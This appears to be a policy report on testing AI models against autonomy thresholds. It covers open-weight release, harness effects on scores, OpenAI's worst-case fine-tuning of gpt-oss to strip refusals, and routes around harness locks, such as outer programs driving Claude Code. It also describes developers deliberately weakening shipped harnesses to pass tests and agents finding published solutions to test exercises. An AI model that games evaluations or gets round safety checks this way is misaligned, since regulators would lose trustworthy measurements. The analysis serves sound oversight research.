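If a regulator finds that a hosted product is more autonomous than it appeared in the first test, the developer can change the product or switch it off. With open weights, the developer can only stop distributing its own copy. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it cannot add protections or revoke access after release.

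Copies of open-weight models spread quickly. For example, an account unrelated to Moonshot AI has a copy of the company's *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A government could stop some use by ordering large hosting companies to remove such copies, but it couldn't remove the copies on private machines or know how many there were.

The developer of an open-weight model wouldn't know how customers run it. Dell lists Moonshot AI's model for one of its servers, for example, and a customer who runs it there sends no requests to Moonshot. Anthropic could report how long Claude Code works between interruptions and how often users approve its requests because it sees much of that activity. No one can compile such figures for a downloaded model, so an inspector can't check whether customers use it the way the test assumed. A test before release therefore has to predict what other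 people will build, and the release can't be undone if the prediction is wrong.

### How training ties a model to a harness

Part of that prediction is how well the model will work in software its developer never saw. Models learn the conventions of the harness they train in, such as how it formats tool calls and when it requires a plan. The 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite comes from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*. They ran four open models in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Other groups had fine-tuned the models for programming, meaning they had trained them further on a narrower set of examples.

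The model with the 29-point loss is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on records of successful work in OpenHands. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by this model and by the model it started from.

| Harness | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (used in training) | 25.2 | 49.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8 | 46.0 | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6 | 35.8 | 8.2 |
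| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0 | 20.4 | 6.4 |

The fine-tuned model scored 29.3 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The original model also scored 11.2 points lower there, so fine-tuning accounts for about 18 points of the difference. Fine-tuning still improved the model's scores in all four harnesses, and the model kept most of its gain in Claude Code. The OpenHands scores come from earlier publications, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other tests themselves, so differences in set-up may also have contributed.

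Another model's score fell further, from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of the model's tool calls. An outsider could probably fix that with a small translation program. Training on a mixture of formats didn't make scores consistent across harnesses. One model trained this way scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

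A developer that trains its model in its own harness may have the strongest harness for that model on the day of release. The lead may be small, as Li and colleagues found for Kimi-K2.7-Code in *Beyond Final Scores*. A regulator who tested only the developer's harness then might get a fair estimate of the most the model could do.

With open weights, that advantage may not last. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between a harness and a model and records everything that passes between them. It uses those records for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The harness doesn't change, so the method works even if the harness's code is secret. Xu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, in four harnesses on 293 programming tasks, then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had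 trained in.

| Harness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code (the model's developer) | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi (open source) | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The best outside harness was 0.4 points behind the developer's before training and 5.2 points ahead afterwards. Repeated runs of an unchanged agent have differed by as much on this benchmark, so the reversal is only suggestive. The 22.6-point gain in Codex is far too large to be chance, and it shows that outsiders can train a model to work in a harness it could barely use before.

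Retraining doesn't always work this well. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained another small Qwen model on records from four harnesses at once. Its average score in those harnesses rose by less than one point, and it showed no clear gain in a fifth. However, the model solved fewer than one task in ten on average in each of the four harnesses, so it had few successes to learn from.

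Outsiders can also fit the harness to the model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used a program to build a harness for each of several open-weight models, with a few hundred practice attempts per model. With its own harness, Google's Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points on a test of defensive security work. The harness built for a different model lowered the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 12.2 points, so an outsider who tests a model only in an unsuitable harness will underestimate what it can do.

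The same problem arises when outsiders change the weights and the harness together. In *CoTrace* (2026), a retrained model fixed 24.7% of a set of software faults in a standard harness and 35.0% in the harness that researchers had developed alongside it. A tester with only the standard harness would have underestimated the model by about ten percentage points. In *JoMoHa* (2026), by contrast, a fixed harness lowered scores, by 4 points for an early version of a model and by 17 for a later one. The effect of a harness on the released weights is therefore a poor guide to its effect after someone retrains them.

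### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure what an attacker could turn it into. The company's paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and several million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build an equivalent one from scratch.

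The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version had a web browser and practised on specialist material, including laboratory instructions in which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. The hacking version practised on 264 competition challenges.

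They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four in-house tests and trailed it on the other three. The hacking version came within three points of o3 on professional-level challenges. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Other methods, such as having the model choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

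These results helped persuade OpenAI to release the model, but they are weaker evidence about autonomy than about dangerous knowledge. Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses in working alone. The model managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up too soon. A better harness can help with all of these, but Wallace and colleagues put much less effort into improving the harness than into improving the weights. They mostly used simple harnesses, and they acknowledge that harnesses with sub-agents have done better elsewhere.

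OpenAI also tracks a third risk, that a model could speed up AI research itself, which is closer to what an autonomy threshold would measure. It tested only the unmodified model for this risk. Wallace and colleagues thought modest further training was unlikely to add much to such skills. The Qwen3 model that nearly doubled its score in OpenHands gives reason to doubt this, though gpt-oss had less to gain because it had already had extensive training as an agent.

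Outside experts reviewed the method but didn't repeat the tests, which OpenAI says took too many resources to duplicate. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI only partly adopted the recommendation to publish clear criteria for a "High" rating. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them. A regulator would need to publish its threshold and either pay for such tests or find a way to check the developer's.

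### Tests of open models in 2026

Moonshot's model card and launch announcement for Kimi K3 report dozens of benchmark scores for the model as released, but describe no comparable attempt to retrain it to be harmful.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI also jointly tested K3's cyber abilities. They switched off the safeguards around the hosted American models in the comparison to measure those models' full ability. They could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and according to TechInformed, their overall estimate of its ability relied on a single benchmark. Moonshot published K3's weights afterwards.

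CAISI has published a fuller assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026. CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI also tested the model's safeguards and found that they allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. Where the safeguards did work, the result applies only to the unmodified model.

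Private evaluators have looked more directly at long unattended work. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks on exercises where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but it completed none of the tasks in a harder set. Such tests are useful evidence about the released model, but only a test like OpenAI's, with a much better harness, would show what the model might become capable of.

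### Judging a release by what others could build

Some people would judge open weights by the most capable system that others could plausibly make from them. In the report's notation, the score would be

W(m, K) = max A(m′, h, b)

Here m′ is any version of the model that an outsider could produce, and the maximum covers every combination of version, harness and token budget that costs no more than K to build and run. If K is near zero, W includes little more than free harnesses and small token budgets, but if K is several million dollars, it also includes retraining on the scale OpenAI assumed.

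The main argument for using W is that nobody can undo the release if the regulator has underestimated the model. OpenAI accepts the principle and writes that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The need also grows as open models improve. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's warning that defenders have only "a short window" before today's most advanced cyber abilities may be available without the same safeguards.

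The objection to W is that it makes the developer responsible for other people's work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model has a time horizon of five hours in its developer's harness, seven in the best outside harness and ten after $2 million of retraining. With a threshold of eight hours, the developer would have to withhold the model because somebody else might spend $2 million retraining it, even though nobody has yet made it highly autonomous. Reed and colleagues object to making one party liable for matters outside its control, and their objection is especially strong here.

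Withholding the model also has drawbacks. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where privacy concerns and expense can rule out other options. Users in that field would lose the model even if they never intended to run it as an agent. And because W is a guess about future engineering, a cautious regulator could block a model that no outsider would ever have improved.

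One response is to count only the risk a release adds. If people could already reach nine hours by spending the same $2 million on another open model, blocking the new one prevents only one extra hour. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss and found that an existing open model scored about as well on most biology tests. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could still make open models dangerous, so a rule based on added risk would also need a fixed ceiling.

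The dispute is then largely about how high to set K. It is reasonable to hold a developer responsible for changes that are cheap and easy to foresee, such as a free harness, a larger token budget or the removal of stops and refusals. K shouldn't exceed the cost of building an equivalent model from scratch, because anyone with that much money doesn't need the release. Between these limits, the case for a high K is stronger than the typical user's budget would suggest, because one outsider can pay for the changes and share the result with everyone else. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights, a case that OpenAI's tests left out. Whether the start-up should have legal duties of its own is a separate question from whether the original developer should have foreseen the retraining and release.

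## Locking a hosted model to the tested harness

Nobody can tie downloaded weights to one harness, but a hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a partner controls. The developer could refuse every request that doesn't come from the harness the regulator tested. If this worked perfectly, customers couldn't switch to another harness, and a score of five hours in the shipped product would be a fair measure of what they could do with the model.

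Anthropic spent much of 2026 restricting which software could run on its Claude subscriptions. It gave technical and commercial reasons, and it never tried to stop outside harnesses altogether, but the dispute shows how such a lock works and what its limits are.

### How a server recognises its own client

A client is a program that sends requests to a server. For a coding agent on a customer's computer, the client is the harness. The server can use three kinds of evidence to identify the client: its sign-in credentials, the name it sends, and the pattern of its requests.

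When a customer signs in, the server issues a sign-in token, a string of characters that the client attaches to later requests. The token identifies the account and its plan. An API key does the same for a customer who pays by usage. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves subscription sign-ins for Claude Code and the company's other apps, and directs developers who build their own products to API keys. But a sign-in token proves only that the account holder signed in at some point, not which program is using the token now.

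The client also sends its name and version. The server largely can't verify these, because the client runs on a machine that the customer controls.

Usage patterns, such as how often requests arrive, how long they continue and whether the client's usual diagnostic reports come with them, can show only how likely it is that a customer is using an outside harness. When most customers are honest, even a low error rate can flag many of them wrongly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a million subscribers use an outside harness, and that a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 19,000 people correctly and 9,800 by mistake, so about a third of the people flagged have done nothing wrong.

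Stronger verification needs something the customer can't alter. Some computers have a security chip that records which software has loaded and signs a report with a key that never leaves the chip. With remote attestation, the server could require this report and answer only clients that match the tested version. This would exclude customers whose machines lack the chip, and the developer would have to register every new version of the harness.

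The developer could also run the harness on its own servers. Customers would then send instructions to the product, not directly to the model, so the server wouldn't need to identify outside clients. But a coding agent needs the customer's files, and some companies won't copy their software to another company's servers.

### Anthropic's restrictions in 2026

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 9 January that OpenCode and other outside harnesses had stopped working with Claude subscriptions. Some had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". According to VentureBeat, he said unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and unusual traffic that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Anthropic's filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company lifted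 those bans. Shihipar said outside tools should use the API.

Many developers thought the real reason for the block was money. The top Claude plan cost $200 a month, and one user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. An outside harness running overnight could use far more of the plan than a person typing. Other subscribers asked why their choice of software mattered, since the plan's usage limits were the same in any client. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the block "very customer hostile".

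In February Anthropic revised its documentation to say that using subscription sign-ins "in any other product, tool, or service" broke its terms. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* describes the angry reaction and Anthropic's reply that it had only clarified existing language. Anthropic still allowed personal experiments with the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents on top of Claude Code, but required anyone building a business on it to use an API key. The line between an experiment and a product remained unclear.

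The largest change came on 4 April. In an email that the Hacker News user firloop posted in *Tell HN*, Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw and soon extending to the others. They could still use these harnesses with their Claude accounts if they paid for "extra usage", which Anthropic bills separately. Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain" that such tools put on its systems. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave the same reason in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

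The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimated that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API access, and reported that some users' costs rose 10- to 50-fold. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source.

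Commenters under firloop's post argued about whether capacity could explain the change. One said that Anthropic could have lowered the five-hour and weekly limits already on every plan if it was short of computing power, and that it was instead subsidising its own tools to keep customers on its platform. Another replied that Anthropic sets its prices expecting most people to use only a fraction of their allowance, and that an agent running day and night uses more than that. Both explanations can be right, because a discount that applies only in the developer's harness saves computing power and also favours that harness.

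Anthropic partly backed down within weeks. KOCPC reported that by 21 April, OpenClaw's documentation said Anthropic staff had again allowed OpenClaw to work through Anthropic's own command-line program on a customer's subscription.

In mid-May Anthropic announced that from 15 June automated use, including use through outside harnesses, would draw on a separate monthly credit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) lists the credit for individuals as $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Customers would spend it at API prices and lose whatever they hadn't used by the end of the month. The developer Theo Browne calculated that people who used certain outside tools would get 25 times less for their money. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that OpenAI was meanwhile offering new business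 customers two months of free Codex use.

Anthropic paused the new credit on the day it was due to start, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that the Agent SDK and outside apps still draw on subscription limits "for now". This doesn't seem to cover every outside harness. In July the blog Invidious Musings, in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), reproduced a notice from the Pi harness that told anyone signing in with a Claude subscription to expect charges per token. The two statements are compatible if by outside apps Anthropic means only those that run on its own toolkit or command-line program.

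Then in October Anthropic began giving many subscribers API credits, which they can spend on agents they build themselves. Max subscribers get $100 or $200 a month, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*.

Throughout these changes, anyone willing to pay API prices could run Claude in an outside harness. Anthropic changed the price and the means of access, which affects how much outsiders use the model more than what they can achieve with it. A long run in the AI Security Institute's tests cost about $10 on average, so a $200 credit would pay for about 20 such runs. API prices are a serious obstacle for a hobbyist who runs an agent continuously, but not for a company with one valuable eight-hour task.

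### Three ways past the lock

A regulator who relies on a lock needs to know which combinations of harness and token budget it leaves available. Let G(L) be the harness gap under a lock L, calculated like G but only over those combinations. The shipped-product test is accurate if G(L) is zero or negative. Users could still connect outside harnesses to the model through the API, by having the harness operate the product itself, or through somebody else's account.

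The API is the main way customers can use the model outside the tested harness. As long as the developer sells API access to everyone, G(L) is about as large as G. A developer could prevent this with a product-only release, in which customers can use the model only inside the developer's product. It would have to give up its API revenue and require partners that host the model to stop selling API access too.

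Even if a developer releases a model only inside its product, other software can operate that product through its ordinary inputs. Claude Code has an automated mode that lets another program give it a task, read the result and send the next task. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic*, OpenClaw can run the copy of Claude Code installed on the user's computer, with the user's own subscription. The server then receives requests from the genuine client, and even remote attestation would confirm that nobody has altered it. But the product is now part of a larger harness, which can supply the plan, restart the work, check the result and answer questions that a person would otherwise have to answer.

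The outer program can't easily change how the product manages its context, and the work still counts towards the plan's usage limit, so b stays at b₀. But the program could still recover much of the autonomy that the developer removed by adding stops. The developer could withdraw the automated mode, but customers use it for routine jobs such as checking every change to a piece of software. Even without that mode, a program can operate many interfaces designed for people.

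Stolen or shared accounts are harder to measure. Anthropic forbids outside developers to collect or store customers' sign-in credentials, and a server can flag accounts with implausible usage. Some misuse will still escape notice, and how much it matters depends on what the account gives access to. An intruder with an API key can run the model in any harness at the victim's expense, but if the harness runs on the developer's servers, the intruder gets only the product that the regulator tested.

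| Type of lock | API | Outside software operating the product | Stolen or shared accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions tied to the developer's harness, API on sale | Open at API prices | Open | Can give access to the product or the API |
| Product-only release, harness on the customer's computer | Closed | Open within the plan's limits | Give access to the product; the server must still verify the client |
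| Product-only release, harness on the developer's servers | Closed | Open within the plan's limits | Give access only to the tested product |

Suppose a model has a time horizon of five hours in the shipped product, seven when outside software operates the product, and nine in the best harness that uses the API. The regulator tests only the shipped product, and the threshold is eight hours. If the developer locks only subscriptions, the model passes even though users can still reach nine hours through the API. If the developer releases the model only in the product, users can reach at most seven hours, so the pass is correct, although the measured score is still two hours too low. With a threshold of six hours, the pass would be wrong under either lock.

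An inspector could reduce this error by treating the automated mode as part of the shipped product. The test would then include a simple program that gives the product tasks and tells it to continue when it stops.

### Approved software for radios and electric bicycles

Regulators of other products already require manufacturers to prevent changes after approval. A software-defined radio's software sets properties such as frequency and power, so new software can make an approved radio interfere with other people's signals. In *Software Defined Radios* (2001), the US Federal Communications Commission required manufacturers to guard against unauthorised changes and created a quicker procedure for approving legitimate ones.

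The current rule, in eCFR's *Software defined radios*, requires manufacturers to ensure that a radio accepts only software "that has been approved" with it. The software also must not let the user exceed the approved frequencies, power or other radio settings. The rule leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer, and a reprint, FCC's *Software defined radios* (2021), includes examples of acceptable methods, such as electronic signatures, hardware that checks new software, and a private network that only authenticated users can download from.

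The FCC's *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2007) limits mandatory certification to radios whose software "is designed or expected to be modified" by someone other than the manufacturer in ways that would affect how they transmit. The FCC narrowed the rule after Cisco, an equipment maker, warned that the rule's definition seemed to cover too many devices. A similar test for AI would cover any model with a public API, since the developer expects other people to write the software around it.

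The router maker TP-Link's case shows how a lock can go too far. In 2016 the company agreed to pay $200,000 because some of its Wi-Fi routers let users exceed the approved power on certain channels. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) explains that users could avoid the US limits by selecting another country in the settings. The violation was in the 2.4 GHz band. The FCC had recently introduced separate software-security requirements for the 5 GHz band, and EFF, a digital rights group, says these unintentionally locked open-source developers out of routers entirely.

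Under the settlement, TP-Link therefore had to keep its routers within the power limits, and it also agreed to work with chip makers and the open-source community so that customers could install other people's firmware, the software built into a device. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) calls the duty to share information with outside developers novel. The regulator wanted a limit on the signal, and manufacturers could meet it most simply by blocking all outside software. An AI developer under pressure to keep its model below an autonomy threshold might likewise block all outside software.

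European law on electric bicycles more closely resembles an autonomy threshold, because a vehicle's legal category depends on how it performs. Regulation (EU) No 168/2013, which governs mopeds and motorcycles, exempts pedal-assisted bicycles with motors of up to 250 watts if the motor stops when the rider stops pedalling and cuts out before 25 kilometres an hour. A bicycle altered to assist at higher speeds no longer meets those conditions. The European standard for these bicycles, EN 15194, includes anti-tampering measures, such as preventing riders from changing the maximum assisted speed.

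Both rules protect a physical limit inside a device that the manufacturer designed. A transmitter's power limit can hold no matter what software controls the transmitter, so a regulator can allow outside software and still enforce the limit. A model has no comparable physical limit on its autonomy, and an outside harness can increase that autonomy without modifying the model.

The closest equivalent to a power limit is a token budget, which the developer can enforce on its servers whatever harness the customer uses. Larger budgets greatly lengthened time horizons in the AI Security Institute's tests, so a strict cap could reduce autonomy considerably. But the developer can see only the requests that reach its servers, not the tasks they belong to. One API customer might send a million short questions a day on behalf of its own users, while another uses the same number of tokens on a single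 long project. A daily cap tight enough to stop the long project would also stop the first customer's business.

### The price of closing the API

Of the ways to lock a model to the tested harness, product-only release would make the test most accurate, but it would also harm other companies most. Cursor and XBOW built their agents on other firms' models. Without an API, they would need the developer's permission or a model of their own. Customers would lose any outside harness that suits their work better than the developer's. The developer would also have less reason to improve its product if nobody else could offer the same model in a better one. Invidious Musings already makes this complaint about Claude Code.

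Competition between developers currently limits this harm. After Anthropic's block in January, OpenCode quickly released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, and OpenAI publicly supported the move. A legal requirement would weaken that protection, because every developer with a model near the threshold would have to lock it, and customers could not switch to a more open developer.

A developer that controls all access also decides who may study or build on its model. VentureBeat describes earlier cases in which Anthropic used this power. In June 2025 the coding tool Windsurf said it had received less than a week's notice before losing nearly all its direct access to Claude 3.x models. In August Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI had reportedly been using Claude to compare models and test the safety of their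 responses. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons in each case, but a mandatory lock would let a developer present similar decisions as compliance with the law.

The loss of independent research would be a particular problem for regulators. Most of the evidence about the harness gap, including Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses, depended on running the same model in different software. Under a complete lock, outsiders could no longer measure how much autonomy the developer's harness suppresses, or how much would become available if the lock failed. The developer could still grant access to evaluators it chose, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could also refuse those most likely to find a problem. A law requiring a lock would therefore need to give qualified evaluators a right to access the model outside the product, and someone other than the developer would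 need to decide who qualifies.

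## Testing with outside harnesses, safety margins and conversion trials

As long as a developer sells API access, its customers can use the model in harnesses the regulator never tested. The regulator could respond by running the model in several existing harnesses, lowering the maximum score a model can get and still pass, to leave room for better harnesses, or paying somebody to try to build a better one.

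### A panel of harnesses

In a panel test, the tester runs the model in the shipped harness and in several outside ones, for instance the four that customers most often use with that developer's models. Every harness gets the same tasks, scoring rules and token budget. The model's official score is the highest it gets in any of them, so a developer gains nothing by weakening its own harness if another on the panel does well.

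Some private evaluators already report results this way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives "best-harness success rates", meaning the model's success rate in whichever harness it did best. In Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, models try to break into current commercial software and devices that contain no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges. Irregular tested it without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so the results describe the ability of the model rather than the product.

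A rule based on the best harness has to specify whether the tester picks one harness for the whole task set or takes the best result on each task. Suppose five harnesses each solve a random 10% of the tasks, independently of one another. Picking one harness gives a score of about 10%, while taking the best result on each task gives about 41%. The higher figure is realistic only for a user who has the resources to run all five and can recognise a correct result.

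The same problem arises with repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but only 28% of its attempts across the set succeeded.

Scores also depend on which harnesses are in the panel, because a model can do badly in a good harness for trivial reasons. OpenCode, for example, couldn't parse one model's tool calls. A developer whose model is near the threshold could deliberately choose an unusual format so that every harness on a published list performs poorly with its model. The tester therefore has to read the failed runs and fix faulty connections between the model and the harness before counting a low score. This takes skill, and the developer may be the only party that knows the format well.

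Taking the highest score also favours any harness that lets the agent cheat. CAISI found three cases where GPT-5 solved a cybersecurity exercise by finding the answer online, including one where it downloaded a published write-up. If one harness on a panel allows web searches and the others don't, it may score highest for that reason alone. CAISI recommends reviewing the run records and setting clear rules about which tools an agent may use.

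Strict rules about tools have a drawback, though, because better tools are one of the main things an outside harness adds. It makes more sense to forbid particular conduct, such as looking up solutions, but it can be hard to decide which conduct to forbid. In one of Irregular's challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a restricted software environment. It found that the software's programmers had published a fix 55 minutes before the test began, worked out what the fix was for, and attacked the version that still lacked it. Irregular counted this as a success because a real attacker could do the same.

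Testing with a panel of harnesses can cost several times as much as a single test. At METR's roughly 1,000 runs per agent and AISI's average of $10 a run, testing five harnesses would cost about $50,000 in computing, and more if the tasks are longer. That is far less than the $120 million that crossing the threshold cost the hypothetical developer in the second section.

### Luck in the highest score

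The highest of several scores tends to be too high. Suppose the model would average exactly 50% in each of five harnesses if the tester could repeat the test indefinitely. In any single test, the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1.5 points of 50%. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value:

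1.16 × 1.5 ≈ 1.7 points

The official score would therefore be about 51.7%, although no harness is better than 50%.

The error grows with the size of the panel and the noise in each score. Liu and Han's reruns imply that a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points on a test as small as their 45 hardest tasks.

| Equally good harnesses on the panel | Average error, standard deviation 1.5 points | Average error, standard deviation 3.8 points |
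|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 7.1 points |

An error of 1.7 points can change a verdict. If a model's success rate falls by ten points each time task length doubles, as in the earlier example, the error adds about 13% to the measured time horizon. A model with a true horizon of 7.5 hours in all five harnesses would typically be measured at about 8.5 hours and fail a test with an eight-hour threshold.

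The error is much smaller if one harness is clearly the best, because luck then seldom decides which one scores highest. If two harnesses truly differ by three points and the standard deviation is 1.5, the error is less than a tenth of a point. But published comparisons have often found harnesses to be about equal, and selection bias is largest in that case.

The remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and score it on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is a fair estimate of how well the chosen harness works. Running every harness several times also reduces the error from luck, but it doesn't correct for a harness having been tuned to those particular tasks, as a new set does.

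Splitting the tasks leaves fewer for each purpose. If the tester uses half of them to choose a harness, the standard deviation of the score on each half rises from 1.5 to about 2.1 points. The tester would then pick the worse of two harnesses that differ by three points about 16% of the time, which lowers the official score by half a point on average. That loss is acceptable because splitting the tasks removes a larger error that would raise the score.

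The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the same rule in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The Network describes tuning and scoring on the same data as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks for early exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

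Those proportions suit an evaluator who rewrites prompts and settings over many rounds, but a regulator choosing among five finished harnesses has much less to tune. The suggested split would leave only 20 to 30 of 100 tasks for the official score, too few to show reliably which side of a threshold a product falls on. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set matters more, so the regulator could reasonably reverse the split.

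### Comparable scores or best performance

In a panel of harnesses, each model can do best with a different harness, which seems unfair if the purpose is to compare models. The International Network deals with this by separating scoring from working conditions. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Working conditions may vary if the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, because testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly shows little about what it could do with a better one.

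An autonomy threshold concerns the most a model can do in realistic conditions. The tasks, scoring rules and token budget should therefore be the same for all models, while the harness varies. A single standard harness would favour the models that suit it, though it would be simpler.

The International Network leaves tests of agents outside its formal scope, although it expects much of its advice to apply to them. For details of harness design, it refers readers to a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft, NIST AI 800-2, as covering both language models and agents. NIST released the draft guidelines, which are voluntary, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March.

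The NIST draft lists four test-design principles: comparability, external validity (conditions that resemble real use), cost control and performance optimisation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". A panel test follows that advice, while a shipped-product test puts external validity first. The draft doesn't set a priority among these principles for regulators, because the right choice depends on what the law is meant to prevent.

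The Princeton researchers argue that all four principles overlook reliability. They ran 14 models five times on each task and found that reliability had improved only slightly while average accuracy rose steadily. They point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. A panel could compare harnesses on how many tasks they complete on every run, as well as on their average scores, because the harness with the highest average might not need the least supervision.

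### Dividing the threshold by a harness factor

A regulator could also keep the shipped-product test and lower the pass mark. Let T be the autonomy threshold and g the harness factor, the largest improvement from outside harnesses that the regulator wants to allow for. A product passes only if

A(m, h₀, b₀) ≤ T/g

If an outside harness can multiply the time horizon by up to g, any product that meets this condition stays at or below T.

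With a threshold of eight hours and g = 1.2, the limit for the shipped product is 6.7 hours, and the five-hour product from the first section passes. With g = 2, the limit is four hours and the same product fails. The result changes at g = 1.6, where the limit is five hours.

This adds almost nothing to the cost of the test, and a second laboratory can repeat it as easily as the original test. Its weakness is that g is the same for every product, but the harness gap varies. Three invented products illustrate this.

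| Product | Shipped harness | Best outside harness | Verdict at g = 1.2 | Verdict at g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 5 hours | 5.5 hours | Passes | Fails |
| Stronger agent | 6 hours | 6.5 hours | Passes | Fails |
| Deliberately weakened agent | 3 hours | 9 hours | Passes | Passes |

The weakened agent is the only one that exceeds eight hours in any harness, and the only one that passes at g = 2. To fail it, the regulator would have to set g above 2.67, which would also fail every other product that scores more than three hours.

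A margin makes a weak harness more expensive. With g = 2, a developer has to get its product below four hours instead of eight, which annoys more customers and loses more revenue. But the margin also gives the makers of the two ordinary agents a reason to weaken their products, which they didn't have under the eight-hour limit.

### Choosing the factor

The published harness gaps are the obvious evidence for choosing g. If success falls by ten points with each doubling of task length, a gap of x points corresponds to g = 2^(x/10). Of the 29 gaps tabulated earlier, 28 were below five points. A factor of about 1.4 would cover them and set the limit at 5.7 hours, so the five-hour product would pass. Covering Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 8.1 points as well would take a factor of 1.75 and reduce the limit to 4.6 hours. The product would then fail because of one result, which came from another company's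 model on command-line tasks.

The conversion from points to hours is just as uncertain. The 8.1-point gap corresponds to a factor of 3.1 in time horizon if success falls by five points with each doubling of task length, but a factor of 1.3 if it falls by 20. A regulator would do better to measure time horizons directly, in both shipped and outside harnesses, than to convert scores from existing benchmarks.

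Other evidence suggests larger factors but is harder to apply. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times more computing power. Converting that figure into hours requires knowing how the time horizon grows with training compute. The figure also includes gains from techniques, such as access to a command line, that a shipped coding agent already uses.

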